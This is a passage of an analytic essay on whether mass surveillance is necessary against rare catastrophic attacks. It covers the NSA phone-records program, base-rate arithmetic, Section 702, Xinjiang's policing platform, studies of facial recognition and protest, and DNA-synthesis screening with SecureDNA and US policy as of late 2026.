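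Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents about the program to journalists, and *The Guardian* published the first article on June 5, 2013. The surveillance court issued its first opinion explaining the program's legal basis that August, seven years after approving it. The board concluded in January 2014 that Section 215 did not authorize the program, though two of its five members disagreed. A federal appeals court ruled against the program in May 2015. In June, Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the bulk collection that November. Under the act, phone companies kept the records, and the government needed a court order to obtain those linked to a specific number. The NSA ended this narrower program in 2019, and Congress let Section 215 lapse in 2020.

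### Violations of the court's rules

In January 2009, the Justice Department told the surveillance court that the NSA had been breaking the court's rules every day since the first order. An automated "alert list" compared incoming call records with nearly 18,000 phone numbers, fewer than 2,000 of which had met the suspicion standard. The government said the NSA had thought the rules covered only records it had already "archived". Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this interpretation "strains credulity". The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, told the court that no single person had fully understood the system's technical design.

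Further violations emerged. Over five days in 2008, 31 analysts searched the phone records without realizing it. Two others searched them using 280 foreign numbers without establishing suspicion. The NSA also put search results that included information about Americans into a database that other intelligence agencies could access. Walton wrote that he no longer had confidence in the government's efforts to comply. He still let the collection continue because officials had sworn that it was vital to national security, but for about six months the NSA needed the court's approval for each number it searched.

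The board saw no evidence of bad faith and attributed the violations to the program's size and complexity. The violations therefore provide little evidence about whether officials would turn such a system on their opponents, but they do show a weakness in the oversight. The court relied on the NSA for its facts, and the NSA did not understand its own system.

This history gives mixed evidence on the entrenchment claim. Congress ended the bulk collection within about two and a half years after the documents leaked, so the program's operators could still be corrected. But official checks had not stopped the program in the more than eleven years before the leak.

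### What the program achieved

Officials defended the program by saying it had prevented attacks. President Obama said the surveillance had averted "at least 50 threats", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA snooping didn't make America much safer, report says*. Other officials and lawmakers claimed as many as 54 prevented attacks, Common Dreams (2014) reported. That figure combined several NSA programs, so it could not show what the phone records had contributed.

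Bulk collection also had practical advantages. With the records already on hand, the NSA could trace a suspect's contacts almost instantly, whereas a subpoena might take days or longer. The NSA kept five years of call records, while regulations required companies to keep theirs for only eighteen months. The second hop could also reveal that two suspects shared a contact whom investigators would otherwise have had no reason to examine. The board accepted these advantages and agreed that an intelligence tool can be valuable even if it never supplies the decisive clue.

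The board then looked for investigations in which the advantages had mattered. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. It also found no case in which the program had directly helped uncover an unknown plot or disrupt an attack. In seven years, the program had arguably helped identify one unknown terrorism suspect. He was not planning an attack, and the FBI might have found him anyway.

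The program did produce leads. Between May 2006 and May 2009, the NSA sent other agencies 277 reports containing about 2,900 phone numbers and other identifiers. Most of the useful information concerned the contacts of people investigators already knew about, and it largely duplicated the FBI's own work. The records also saved investigators time by helping to show that some foreign plots had no American connection, but the board doubted that this justified collecting everyone's call records.

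Researchers at the think tank New America studied terrorism cases rather than the program's files. *Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?* (2014), by Peter Bergen and three colleagues, examined what had first prompted the investigations of 225 people charged in the United States with terrorism since September 11. All 225 had been recruited by al-Qaeda or a like-minded group, or inspired by its ideology, according to PBS's *NSA surveillance doesn't stop terrorism, report claims* (2014). Most of the investigations began with traditional methods such as informants, tips from local communities or targeted intelligence operations. The phone-records program had helped start at most 1.8 percent of the cases, or about four.

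A critic writing for Lawfare, a website on national security law, called the study "fatally flawed". Its sample of people charged in American courts leaves out plots that intelligence agencies disrupted abroad or stopped without a prosecution. Prosecutors may also keep secret sources out of court papers. The board's access to classified material makes up for some of these gaps, so its finding is stronger than the study's.

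Both reviews are weaker evidence about small actors who work alone. The NSA's searches spread outward from known suspects, so they would miss a person who had never called one, or who called only family and local businesses. A supporter of the necessity claim could argue that the program failed because it collected too little about each person, and that the remedy is to collect more about everyone and have software look for signs of an attack.

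### The arithmetic of rare attackers

Suppose that 1,000 people in a population of 330 million are plotting attacks. A detector catches 99 percent of them and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of everyone else. The result is

true alarms: 1,000 × 0.99 = 990

false alarms: 329,999,000 × 0.001 ≈ 330,000

The detector flags about 333 innocent people for each plotter it catches, so a flagged person has only a 0.3 percent chance of being a plotter. Bostrom thinks a frightened public would accept the detention of a hundred innocent people per plotter, which is less than a third of the detector's ratio.

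A higher detection rate would barely help. Catching all 1,000 plotters would lower the number of innocent people flagged per plotter caught from 333 to 330. To lower it to one, the detector could wrongly flag only about three people in a million.

A flag need not lead to an arrest, but if checking each innocent person took an investigator one week, the false alarms would occupy almost 7,000 investigators for a year. A second test would reduce the work. If it had the same accuracy and its errors were unrelated to those of the first, about 980 plotters and only 330 innocent people would be flagged by both. In practice, the errors would often be related. A toxicology student or a reporter who talks to extremists may be flagged by both tests for the same reason. If half the innocent people flagged by the first test were also flagged by the second, 165,000 would remain, or about 168 per plotter.

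Searching outward from a suspect, as the NSA did, is another way to deal with the low base rate. If one of a suspect's 75 direct contacts is a plotter, investigators have a manageable list. The advantage disappears as the search extends to contacts of contacts. Even if ten of the 421,875 people at the third hop were plotters, they would be only about one in 42,000.

### What modern AI changes

AI can make the second test much less work. A language model could compare a flagged person's messages with their purchases and travel, and filter out many false alarms before an investigator saw them. These data would also help distinguish people whose phone records look alike. A model with knowledge of chemistry might recognize preparations for a weapon without having learned from earlier attackers, which would be an advance on the NSA's contact searches.

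However, the expense of checking people also limited what a government could do with its records. If a check takes a week of staff time, officials have to choose whom to examine. If it costs a few cents, they can examine everyone who attended a protest, and even the people the software clears will have had their messages read. More than two dozen advocacy groups raised a similar concern in a November 2026 letter to congressional leaders. They wrote that AI makes it cheaper to analyze Americans' data, including data the government buys, and so to reveal people's "habits, associations, and beliefs", according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew*.

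AI also cannot supply the missing history of attacks. Bergen and colleagues found 225 people to study over twelve years. If a detector trained on other cases recognized every one of them, testers could say with 95 percent confidence only that it misses fewer than about 1.3 percent of such people, so the 99 percent detection rate in the example would still be unproven. If it recognized all of ten past attackers who used pathogens, its miss rate could still be as high as 26 percent. To show that a system lets through no more than one attempt in 12,000, the standard for Bostrom's most lethal case, testers would need about 36,000 past attackers and no misses.

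False alarms are easier to measure than missed attackers, because almost everyone is innocent. A government could learn fairly quickly how many innocent people its system flags and still not know whether it would catch the next attacker. It could test the system by hiring people to imitate plotters, but they would behave the way its staff imagine plotters behave. Real attackers would adapt, for example by keeping their phones away from their preparations.

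### Section 702 at the end of 2026

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a related power still in use, lets intelligence agencies require American companies to hand over the calls, emails and other messages of foreigners believed to be abroad. It covers what people say as well as whom they contact, but each collection starts from a chosen target. In a second report in July 2014, the oversight board judged Section 702 considerably more valuable than the phone-records program, which suggests that targeted surveillance can work where collecting everyone's phone records did not.

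When Americans write to a foreign target, their messages still enter the database. The FBI can then search for an American by name without a warrant, and it has used this power for purposes well beyond foreign intelligence. Locke Step recounts in *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill* that in April 2022 the surveillance court counted more than 278,000 improper searches. They included searches for people arrested during the George Floyd protests, suspects in the January 6 attack on the Capitol and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. A federal judge in Brooklyn later ruled that the FBI had violated the Constitution by searching for one US resident's messages without a warrant, though she did not exclude the evidence.

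Supporters say the problem is under control. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, has called Section 702 the country's "most rigorously overseen" surveillance program and said he has seen "zero evidence of abuse", according to Mother Jones' *Top intelligence Democrat says GOP should renew spy program* (2026). FBI director Kash Patel puts compliance at over 99 percent. But Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* describes a still-unpublished ruling in which the surveillance court criticized agencies for using filters to retrieve Americans' messages without logging these retrievals as searches, which means a compliance rate calculated from logged searches would miss them.

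The law lapsed on June 12, 2026. The House had voted in April to extend it to 2029, but on June 5 the Senate voted 47–52 against taking up the bill. On June 11, the House rejected even a three-week extension, 198–218. The surveillance continued because the court had approved a year of collection in March, and the law lets such approvals stay in effect until they expire. The current approvals last until March 17, 2027, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, testified that the lapse had caused no substantial drop in collection but warned that companies might start refusing to cooperate.

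In November, Clayton, the Attorney General and the CIA director asked Congress to restore the law. Some supporters want to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill. Opponents want a separate vote on requiring a warrant before anyone searches for an American. As of November 18, Congress had not decided whether to include the renewal in the defense bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), published on December 4.

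Congress has therefore shown that it can refuse the executive branch a surveillance power that the executive wants. But collection can continue for nine months after the law ends, which gives supporters time to win a new vote before it stops.

### Whether an engineered pandemic would change the judgment

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, thinks the United States has at times given up too much liberty for security, even when the threat was real. In *All Watched Over*, a July 2026 post on the blog Windows on Theory, he points out that there were many Soviet spies during the McCarthy period and that the NSA of Snowden's time faced real terrorist organizations. "But in hindsight we realized that the tradeoff wasn't worth it," he writes. He uses the two episodes to warn against handing control of advanced AI to a government or a single company for the sake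 of safety. He favors safeguards but wants people to be empirical about both the risks and how well the methods work. He argues that seeking perfect safety against every risk would fail and would take away people's liberty.

The board's findings support him on the phone-records program, which added little security and seriously reduced privacy. But his examples don't include an attack that could kill millions. A single engineered pandemic could do more harm than all the terrorism of the Snowden years, and a society that judges its policies only in hindsight may discover its mistake too late to prevent those deaths.

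*The Adaptability Dividend* (2025), an essay from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes a future in which a student with some computing power and a $200 DNA order could cause devastation. It nevertheless rejects mass surveillance, which it notes failed to prevent attacks such as those in Boston and Paris, and recommends early warning and resilience instead. Those failures show that surveillance is unreliable, but not that it never works, and even an unreliable defense against a pandemic could save many lives.

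The number of lives that surveillance would save depends on the share of attacks it would stop. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year of an engineered pandemic that would kill a million Americans. The expected loss is 10,000 lives a year. A system that stopped half of such attacks would save an average of 5,000 lives a year, and many people might accept extensive monitoring for that. If the system stopped only 1.8 percent, the highest share of investigations that Bergen and colleagues credited the phone records with starting, it would save 180. If it stopped none, it would save no lives, however large the pandemic.

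The possibility of a pandemic therefore weakens Barak's appeal to history more than his demand for evidence. It is a good reason to spend far more on defense and to accept some loss of privacy for a measure that works. But engineered pandemics are so rare that nobody can test a system for detecting plotters against past cases, and the phone-records program gives little reason to assume that such a system would succeed.

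## Surveillance in Xinjiang and how counterterrorism tools entrench a government

In Xinjiang, a region of western China with about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims, the government collects far more about each person than the NSA's phone-records program did. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines records of residents' movements, contacts and habits to flag people for investigation. Officials justify it as a defense against terrorism.

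### What the platform collects and flags

Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) explains how the platform works by examining the app that police use with it. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app in early 2018 and asked Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse engineer it. The researchers could read the code and recreate many of the screens, but they had no password and never connected to the central system, so they could not see how it analyzes the data.

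The platform receives data from street cameras, some with facial recognition, and from devices that pick up the identifying codes of nearby phones and computers. It also receives data from checkpoints, gas stations, electricity records, and visitor logs at schools and housing compounds. Officials who visit people at home add details such as height, blood type, car color and religious status. The platform links these records to each person's national identity number. The authorities have also taken DNA samples, fingerprints and iris scans from residents aged 12 to 65, which police can link to the same number.

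The app lists 36 "person types" for special attention. A few have a plausible connection to violence, such as relatives of people who blew themselves up, or people who know welding and how to make explosives. Most do not, such as people who seldom use their front door, people who have given up their smartphones, people who collect money for a mosque "with enthusiasm", and households that use an abnormal amount of electricity. The app also treats 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and many virtual private networks, which hide what a user does online.

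A long list of weak signs will flag many people even if each sign is rare. One of the 36 types is simply "other". Suppose each of the remaining 35 fits a random 1 percent of the population. The share of people who fit at least one is then

1 − 0.99³⁵ ≈ 30 percent

Among 13 million people, that would be about 3.9 million.

### From a flag to detention

When the platform flags someone, it can send an officer an "investigative mission". If the person has stayed abroad "for too long", for example, the officer questions them or their relatives about the trip and their foreign contacts. If the traveler is present, the officer also checks their phone for banned content and "unusual software". The officer then records whether the person seems suspicious and whether police should investigate further.

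The authorities also use the system to list people for officials to consider detaining. Official documents instruct these officials that those "who ought to be taken, should be taken". Detainees have no right to a lawyer. People who are not detained may still be unable to leave their home district, enter public places or travel abroad, and some checkpoints receive real-time warnings about them.

One woman told Human Rights Watch that officers had found WhatsApp on her husband's phone while he was visiting Xinjiang. He explained that phones in the country where he lived came with it installed. The officers asked for a receipt, and she sent one. Shortly afterward, the authorities took him to a political education camp.

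Much of the platform appeared to run on simple rules, such as investigating anyone who drives a car registered to someone else. The authorities relied on people for the hard work, and since 2014 had sent 200,000 officials to visit and watch residents, or one for every 65 Turkic Muslims. Human Rights Watch considered it unclear how long the authorities could keep up such labor-intensive investigations, but AI could take over much of the checking.

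The platform has so far continued despite those doubts. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems used by police, armed forces and other public bodies in six countries, and lists the Xinjiang platform among those still expanding. The paper draws mostly on sources examined in July and August 2025.

### The attacks and the government's account of its results

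Xinjiang has suffered serious violence. After riots in its capital, Urumqi, in 2009, the government increased surveillance and police recruitment in response. In 2014, a bombing struck a market in the city. The Turkistan Islamic Party, an armed group, claimed responsibility for attacks in Urumqi and Beijing, and some Uyghurs joined armed groups in Syria. In a March 2019 white paper, the government said it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014. Officials say their systems target terrorists "with precision".

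Outsiders cannot check these claims because the government tightly controls information about the violence. Chinese law also defines terrorism and extremism so broadly that authorities can punish people for wearing "abnormal" beards, so an arrest does not show that someone planned an attack.

Even the government's own count of terrorism arrests casts doubt on the claim of precision. Human Rights Watch cites credible estimates that the camps held up to one million people. One million would be one in 13 of the region's Turkic Muslims, and about 77 people in the camps for every person arrested as a terrorist. Bostrom thought a frightened public would accept the imprisonment of a hundred innocent people for every plotter. Xinjiang may have come close to that ratio after much smaller attacks than he had in mind.

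The case therefore does little to settle whether such surveillance is necessary. Even if attacks became rarer, nobody could attribute the decline to the software, because the authorities were also detaining people in large numbers, restricting travel and sending officials into homes. Human Rights Watch concludes that countering genuine terrorism is not a central goal of the system. It found the word "terrorism" on only one page of the app. This is weak evidence, since the central system could contain material that the app does not. The list of person types is better evidence, because it shows what officers were told to look for.

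### How surveillance keeps a government in power

Surveillance can help rulers stay in office in four ways, which reinforce one another. Most directly, it lets police find organizers before they have many followers. Moscow's Sfera system, introduced to let metro passengers pay with their faces, is an example. Sania and colleagues cite reports that, as of 2022, police had used it to detain 141 residents for taking part in protests. Many people who had joined earlier protests also said police arrested them ahead of major holidays, before any new protest had begun.

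Early arrests also keep citizens from learning how many others share their discontent. In the sociologist Mark Granovetter's threshold model of crowds, each person joins once enough others have. Suppose 100 people want to protest. One will go out alone, another will join once one person is out, a third once two are out, and so on, until all 100 are in the street. If police arrest only the person who would have gone second, the third never sees two protesters, so only the first person protests. The other 98 stay home, although they are as unhappy as before.

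Fear of being overheard has a similar effect. Many former Xinjiang residents told Human Rights Watch that they avoided saying anything of substance to relatives, to neighbors, or on social media. As a result, a government with access to private messages may know more about public anger than the people who are angry do.

Surveillance also makes rulers less dependent on the loyalty of the police. Officers facing a large crowd may refuse to attack it, but a small staff can identify the protesters from video and have them arrested at home. In Xinjiang, the government instead used a very large workforce and watched it closely. The app records officers' locations when they submit information and scores their work for their superiors. Officials who fall short risk detention, because the same campaign detains officials whom the authorities consider disloyal.

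Such monitoring could also protect a ruler from rivals at the top, since phone and travel records would show which ministers and generals were meeting in private. This is an inference, because the evidence from Xinjiang concerns lower-level officials. But whoever runs the system can also watch the ruler, and may become the ruler's most dangerous rival.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

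*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the best quantitative evidence that surveillance reduces political opposition. It combines news reports of 9,267 protests, political demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with a database of about three million government contracts. In 28,023 of those contracts, police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies. The main analysis covers purchases by prefectures, the level of government below the province.

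Security agencies bought more facial recognition technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. This makes it hard to measure whether the technology works, because the places with the most unrest buy the most of it. Simply comparing places could make it look useless or even harmful.

Beraja and colleagues used the weather to get around this problem. Rain, thunder and visibility affect whether people protest, and local officials cannot control them. The economists identified the conditions that tended to accompany unrest, then asked whether those conditions produced less of it in prefectures that had already bought more facial recognition. Their basic estimate is

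effect of favorable weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × A

where A is the prefecture's past purchases, in standard deviations above the average. In an average prefecture the effect is 0.92. One standard deviation higher, it is 0.69, or a quarter less. Prefectures that had bought both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras saw the effect fall by about half, while cameras alone made no clear difference.

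The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from almost no reduction to about half. The result is somewhat firmer when the economists account for income, population and government revenue together. They also tested other explanations. Facial recognition bought by public bodies such as hospitals, schools and banks had no clear effect on unrest, which suggests that police use mattered more than a general enthusiasm for technology. Accounting for police hiring barely changed the result.

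Police forces that bought the technology may also have become harsher in ways the data do not capture, which could explain some of the reduction in unrest. Censorship could hide some unrest from the news, although the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which censors may treat differently. The economists do not claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI. Their study shows that the technology probably suppresses some unrest, but not that the government would have lost power without it.

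The study also offers evidence that facial recognition reduces the need for police. Departments hired fewer officers in the year after buying it, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol.

Political demand also helped the industry grow. Two years after winning their first security contract in a place with recent unrest, companies had produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 percent. Some of these were for commercial customers. The companies also became about three times as likely to start exporting.

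### Exports to other governments

Those exports could spread the same methods of control to other countries. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) lists 1,636 international deals made between 2008 and 2021. China accounted for 250 and the United States for 215. The data come largely from company announcements. The paper's definition of surveillance is broad enough to include security equipment for a bridge, so not every deal helped a government watch its citizens.

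Compared with its sales of other advanced technology, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. American exports showed no such pattern. Chinese foreign aid did not explain the difference.

Autocracies and weak democracies also bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of domestic unrest. They did not buy more of China's other advanced technology in those years, and mature democracies showed no similar pattern. This suggests that buyers wanted the systems for political control. The purchases coincided with less fair elections and other signs of institutional decline. This does not establish that surveillance caused the decline, because a government that has decided to weaken its opponents may both buy cameras and harass candidates.

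### Whether surveillance weakens democracies

China was authoritarian long before it had facial recognition. Since 1949, the Communist Party has kept secret political files and tied people to a registered place of residence. Those controls weakened after 1979, when economic reform let millions of people move for work. According to Human Rights Watch, modern technology allowed the government to restore much of that control in Xinjiang while still letting workers move where the economy needed them. The case is therefore good evidence that surveillance can strengthen an existing dictatorship, but not that it would turn a democracy into one.

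The trade data give some reason to doubt that surveillance AI by itself would entrench a government in a mature democracy. Mature democracies averaged 18.2 import deals each, compared with 8.5 for autocracies and weak democracies. Yet Beraja and colleagues found no decline in the quality of elections when mature democracies imported Chinese systems. Their measures cover things like whether the opposition can run and whether election monitors are present, so they would probably miss quieter abuses, such as an intelligence service collecting damaging information on legislators. The data also end in 2021, before language models could cheaply search through what such systems collect.

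Sania and colleagues are more worried. They found some of the same weaknesses in democracies as in autocracies, including databases joined for new purposes and safeguards that do little in practice. British police have wide discretion over when to deploy facial-recognition vans. Users of the American company Flock Safety's license-plate cameras must log a reason for each search, but many entries are too vague for an auditor to check. The comparison is less useful for judging whether democracy is in danger, because the researchers looked for features that enable authoritarian practices and left features that restrain such practices to later research.

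Only one of the six systems, Amsterdam's SlimmeCheck, has been formally dismantled. The city built it to detect welfare fraud and tested it before wider use. The tests showed that it was more likely to wrongly flag applicants who were not Dutch citizens or had non-Western nationalities. The city published its pilot results, outside evaluators took part, and officials shut the system down after a series of bias audits.

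In Amsterdam, unlike in Xinjiang, outsiders could examine the system, the public could learn about its errors, and officials could cancel it without risking their freedom. The decision was also fairly easy because the system was a fraud detector still in its trial stage. Ending an established counterterrorism program is harder, though the US Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records after a leak made it public.

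Russia's 2022 law on biometric data exempts intelligence and law enforcement agencies from its limits on keeping and sharing such data, so police can use a metro payment system against protesters without breaking those limits.

Weak democracies face the greatest danger, because they may acquire the technology during unrest, before their courts and legislatures are strong enough to control it. But strong institutions can also struggle to control surveillance when nobody runs the whole system. Flock Safety's license-plate cameras operate in more than 6,000 American cities, and many belong to businesses, homeowners' associations and private citizens, so a city that removes its own cameras leaves the rest of the network in place. Informal sharing agreements have also let federal agencies get around state limits on the data.

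## Screening DNA orders

A company that makes DNA to order needs to check only its own customers, whereas the platform in Xinjiang collects data on everyone in the region. A biologist sends the company a sequence as a text file of the letters A, C, G and T, and the company builds the molecule and ships it. Researchers use such DNA to develop vaccines and cancer treatments, but the same service could supply the genetic material of a dangerous virus.

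### Why suppliers are a chokepoint

Someone who wanted a virus once had to find it in nature or get it from a laboratory that kept it. DiEuliis (2017) points out in *Options for Synthetic DNA Order Screening, Revisited* that synthesis removes that step, because anyone can look up the sequences of many viruses online. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024) report in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* that scientists first built an infectious virus from synthetic DNA in 2002, at more than $10 per base pair (one letter and its partner on the opposite strand). The price has since fallen more than a thousandfold, and the number of people with the necessary skills has grown from dozens to many thousands.

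Most laboratories still buy their DNA from specialized companies. A supplier sees an order before any weapon exists, has the customer's address and can refuse to ship. It can do this even if the customer got all their instructions from an open-weight AI model.

Better AI models would make this check more important. Homeland Security Newswire reports that researchers at SecureBio and RAND read the novices' conversations with AI from the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues and found that the models often gave wrong advice. More accurate models might help novices more, but novices would still have to obtain the DNA.

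### From order to referral

A DNA supplier first compares the ordered sequence with a database of known pathogens and toxins. Gammack, an executive at one supplier, explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that if part of the sequence matches, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make it. Companies like his also check that customers are who they claim to be and have a legitimate reason to buy.

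A supplier cannot tell from a DNA sequence alone whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. If a vaccine laboratory orders part of a regulated virus, the supplier can confirm that the laboratory exists, that the person ordering works there and that a biosafety committee approved the project, then fill the order. If someone with no laboratory and no explanation orders the same sequence, the supplier can refuse, keep a record of the request and alert the authorities.

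Much of this screening is voluntary. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, follow a common screening protocol, but Gammack calls the arrangement "largely an honor system". Screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it may win customers from those that screen.

### How SecureDNA hides the order and the list

Screening creates two secrets. Customers' sequences may be valuable trade secrets, and a list of hazards that includes predicted dangerous variants could help an attacker. SecureDNA, a free screening system run by a Swiss foundation, protects both. It is a working example of structured transparency, because it is designed to reveal only whether an order matches a hazard. Baum and colleagues, who built it, describe these steps:

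1. The customer sends the sequence to the supplier, as in any order. A program on the supplier's computer cuts it into short overlapping pieces and also translates it into fragments of protein.
2. The program disguises each piece with a random number and sends the result to several key servers.
3. Each key server applies its own share of a secret key. In a setup with five servers, any three can complete the calculation together, but two cannot learn anything about the key.
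4. The program removes the random number, which leaves a coded fingerprint of the piece.
5. The program sends the fingerprints to a database, which holds fingerprints of the hazards made with the same key. Identical pieces have identical fingerprints, so the database can find matches without holding either sequence in readable form.
6. The database returns "accepted", "alert" or "denied", with a signed and dated certificate that the supplier ran the check. A supplier's staff can overrule the decision, but on a tabletop synthesizer, a machine that makes DNA in the customer's own laboratory, it is final.

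In a standard version of the calculation used to disguise the sequence, x is a piece of the sequence converted to a number, b is the supplier's random number, and k is the secret key.

supplier sends: xᵇ

key servers return: (xᵇ)ᵏ = xᵇᵏ

supplier undoes b: (xᵇᵏ)^(1/b) = xᵏ

The key servers receive only xᵇ, which doesn't reveal x because b is random. The supplier gets the fingerprint xᵏ but can't work out k, because the calculation uses a form of arithmetic that is extremely hard to reverse. If the fingerprints didn't depend on a secret key, an eavesdropper could fingerprint every known gene and look for matches. The key servers also limit how many requests they answer, which stops anyone from reconstructing the hazard list by trial and error.

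| Party | Can see | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Their own order and the decision | The full hazard list |
| Supplier | The customer's identity, the full order and any match | The full hazard list |
| Key servers | Disguised pieces | The order, its fingerprints and the hazards |
| Database operator | Fingerprints, the order's length, which entries match, and possibly overlaps between orders | The order and the hazards in readable form |
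| Scientists who add hazards | The hazards they add | Customers' orders and, if the system is set up that way, other scientists' additions |

This protects an order from outsiders but not from the supplier, which must know the sequence to make it and the address to ship it. The protection would also fail if an intruder controlled enough key servers at the same time. To make that harder, the servers regularly replace their shares of the key.

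Cryptography also cannot establish that a virologist has an honest purpose. Laboratories that study dangerous viruses need to order their DNA, so SecureDNA lets authorized researchers present an electronic exemption along with a physical security key. Someone must first verify who the researchers are and what they may work on, so the process still requires real identities, both when a supplier vets a customer and when an authority grants an exemption.

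Baum and colleagues tested the system on more than 150,000 genes and shorter pieces of DNA that suppliers in the United States, Europe and China had already made. The system denied 0.41 percent of them, or roughly 600. Every denied gene was closely related to a listed hazard, so the researchers counted no random false alarms. But these were ordinary commercial orders, so most of the denials would presumably have affected honest scientists.

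The number of people to check is still manageable. Baum and colleagues estimate that the system would initially deny fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide, or fewer than 36,500 a year. Even if each took an investigator a week, about 760 investigators could handle them, compared with almost 7,000 for the hypothetical search of the American population for plotters. The test used ordinary orders, so it measured false alarms but not how many hazards the system would miss.

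### The rules in late 2026

The US government's first screening guidance, issued in 2010, was voluntary, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). In April 2024, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published a framework that required recipients of federal life-science funding to buy from suppliers that screen orders. Suppliers to federally funded researchers had to comply from April 26, 2025, according to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*.

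Nine days after that date, President Trump ordered OSTP to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. More than 400 days later, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) was still asking in a letter whether a new version existed. Under the old framework, suppliers were also supposed to start screening on October 13, 2026 for sequences whose function makes them dangerous, even if they don't resemble a listed pathogen. Ram (2026) reported in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that, as of October 2, the government had not issued its promised guidance on how to do this.

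The replacement policy came out on November 5, 2026, 15 months late. The nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its main terms. Recipients of federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and tabletop synthesizers only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must verify its customers, put every order of at least 50 nucleotides (letters) through an approved screening service and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening services and maintain the list of dangerous sequences.

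The screening services must report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers must report concerns they cannot resolve. A service built like SecureDNA would detect that an order matched a hazard but would not have the customer's name, so the supplier would have to provide it.

These requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, so the last will apply from October 2027. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, published on November 30, advised research organizations to prepare before the purchasing deadlines arrived.

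| Measure | Whom it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry consortium's protocol | Member companies | Voluntary practice |
| US health department guidance, 2023 | Suppliers and users of synthetic DNA | Voluntary; the new policy will replace parts of it |
| US national policy, November 2026 | Recipients of federal life-science funding and their suppliers | Issued; duties phase in until October 2027 |
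| S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | Suppliers, including those with only private customers | Bills in Congress |
| European Commission's Biotech Act, December 2025 | Suppliers in the European Union | Proposal |
| UK screening guidance, October 2024 | Suppliers and buyers | Voluntary |

The Senate bill would direct the Commerce Department to require suppliers to screen both orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed a June 2026 open letter supporting mandatory screening, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). But the bill will expire if it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in January, and NTI is already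 urging the next Congress to pass a combined version.

American rules may matter abroad even without a treaty. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to the American market. This market pressure would spread screening without requiring any government to monitor its population, unlike the pressure Bostrom expects on states that refuse surveillance. But it gives companies that do no business with the United States no reason to screen.

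### Orders and machines that escape the checks

Baum and colleagues report that members of the industry consortium screen an estimated 80 percent of the world's DNA synthesis, measured by output. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, published by the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, set goals for the share of companies instead. By 2030, they want more than 80 percent of companies to screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want policies to keep attackers from working out which companies might let an order through.

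Suppose that 80 percent of suppliers screen, that each of them catches 90 percent of dangerous orders, and that an attacker picks one supplier at random. The chance of catching the order is

0.80 × 0.90 = 72 percent

In the hypothetical example from Kempkey and colleagues, this would lower the success rate from 5 to 1.4 percent and the expected casualties from 5,000 to 1,400 a year, if every attacker needed to order DNA. That would be a large gain against a weapon with limited effects. For a pathogen that could kill billions, letting through 28 percent of attempts is far above Bostrom's standard of about one in 12,000, so screening would have to be combined with other defenses.

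The new American policy has another gap, since it does not cover anyone who buys DNA without federal funds. A company that sells only to private customers therefore has little reason to pay for screening. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who helped build SecureDNA, hopes that suppliers will respond by screening all their customers. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST will get enough money for the work. Both views appear in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of reporting in *Science*.

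Tabletop synthesizers raise a different problem because their owners don't have to send each order to a company. The new policy requires a machine to block any job that an approved screening service has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. Baum and colleagues say a $50 computer can run SecureDNA's program on such a machine, so cost need not be an obstacle. But the policy covers only new machines. 王 reports that it encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange older ones but does not require them to.

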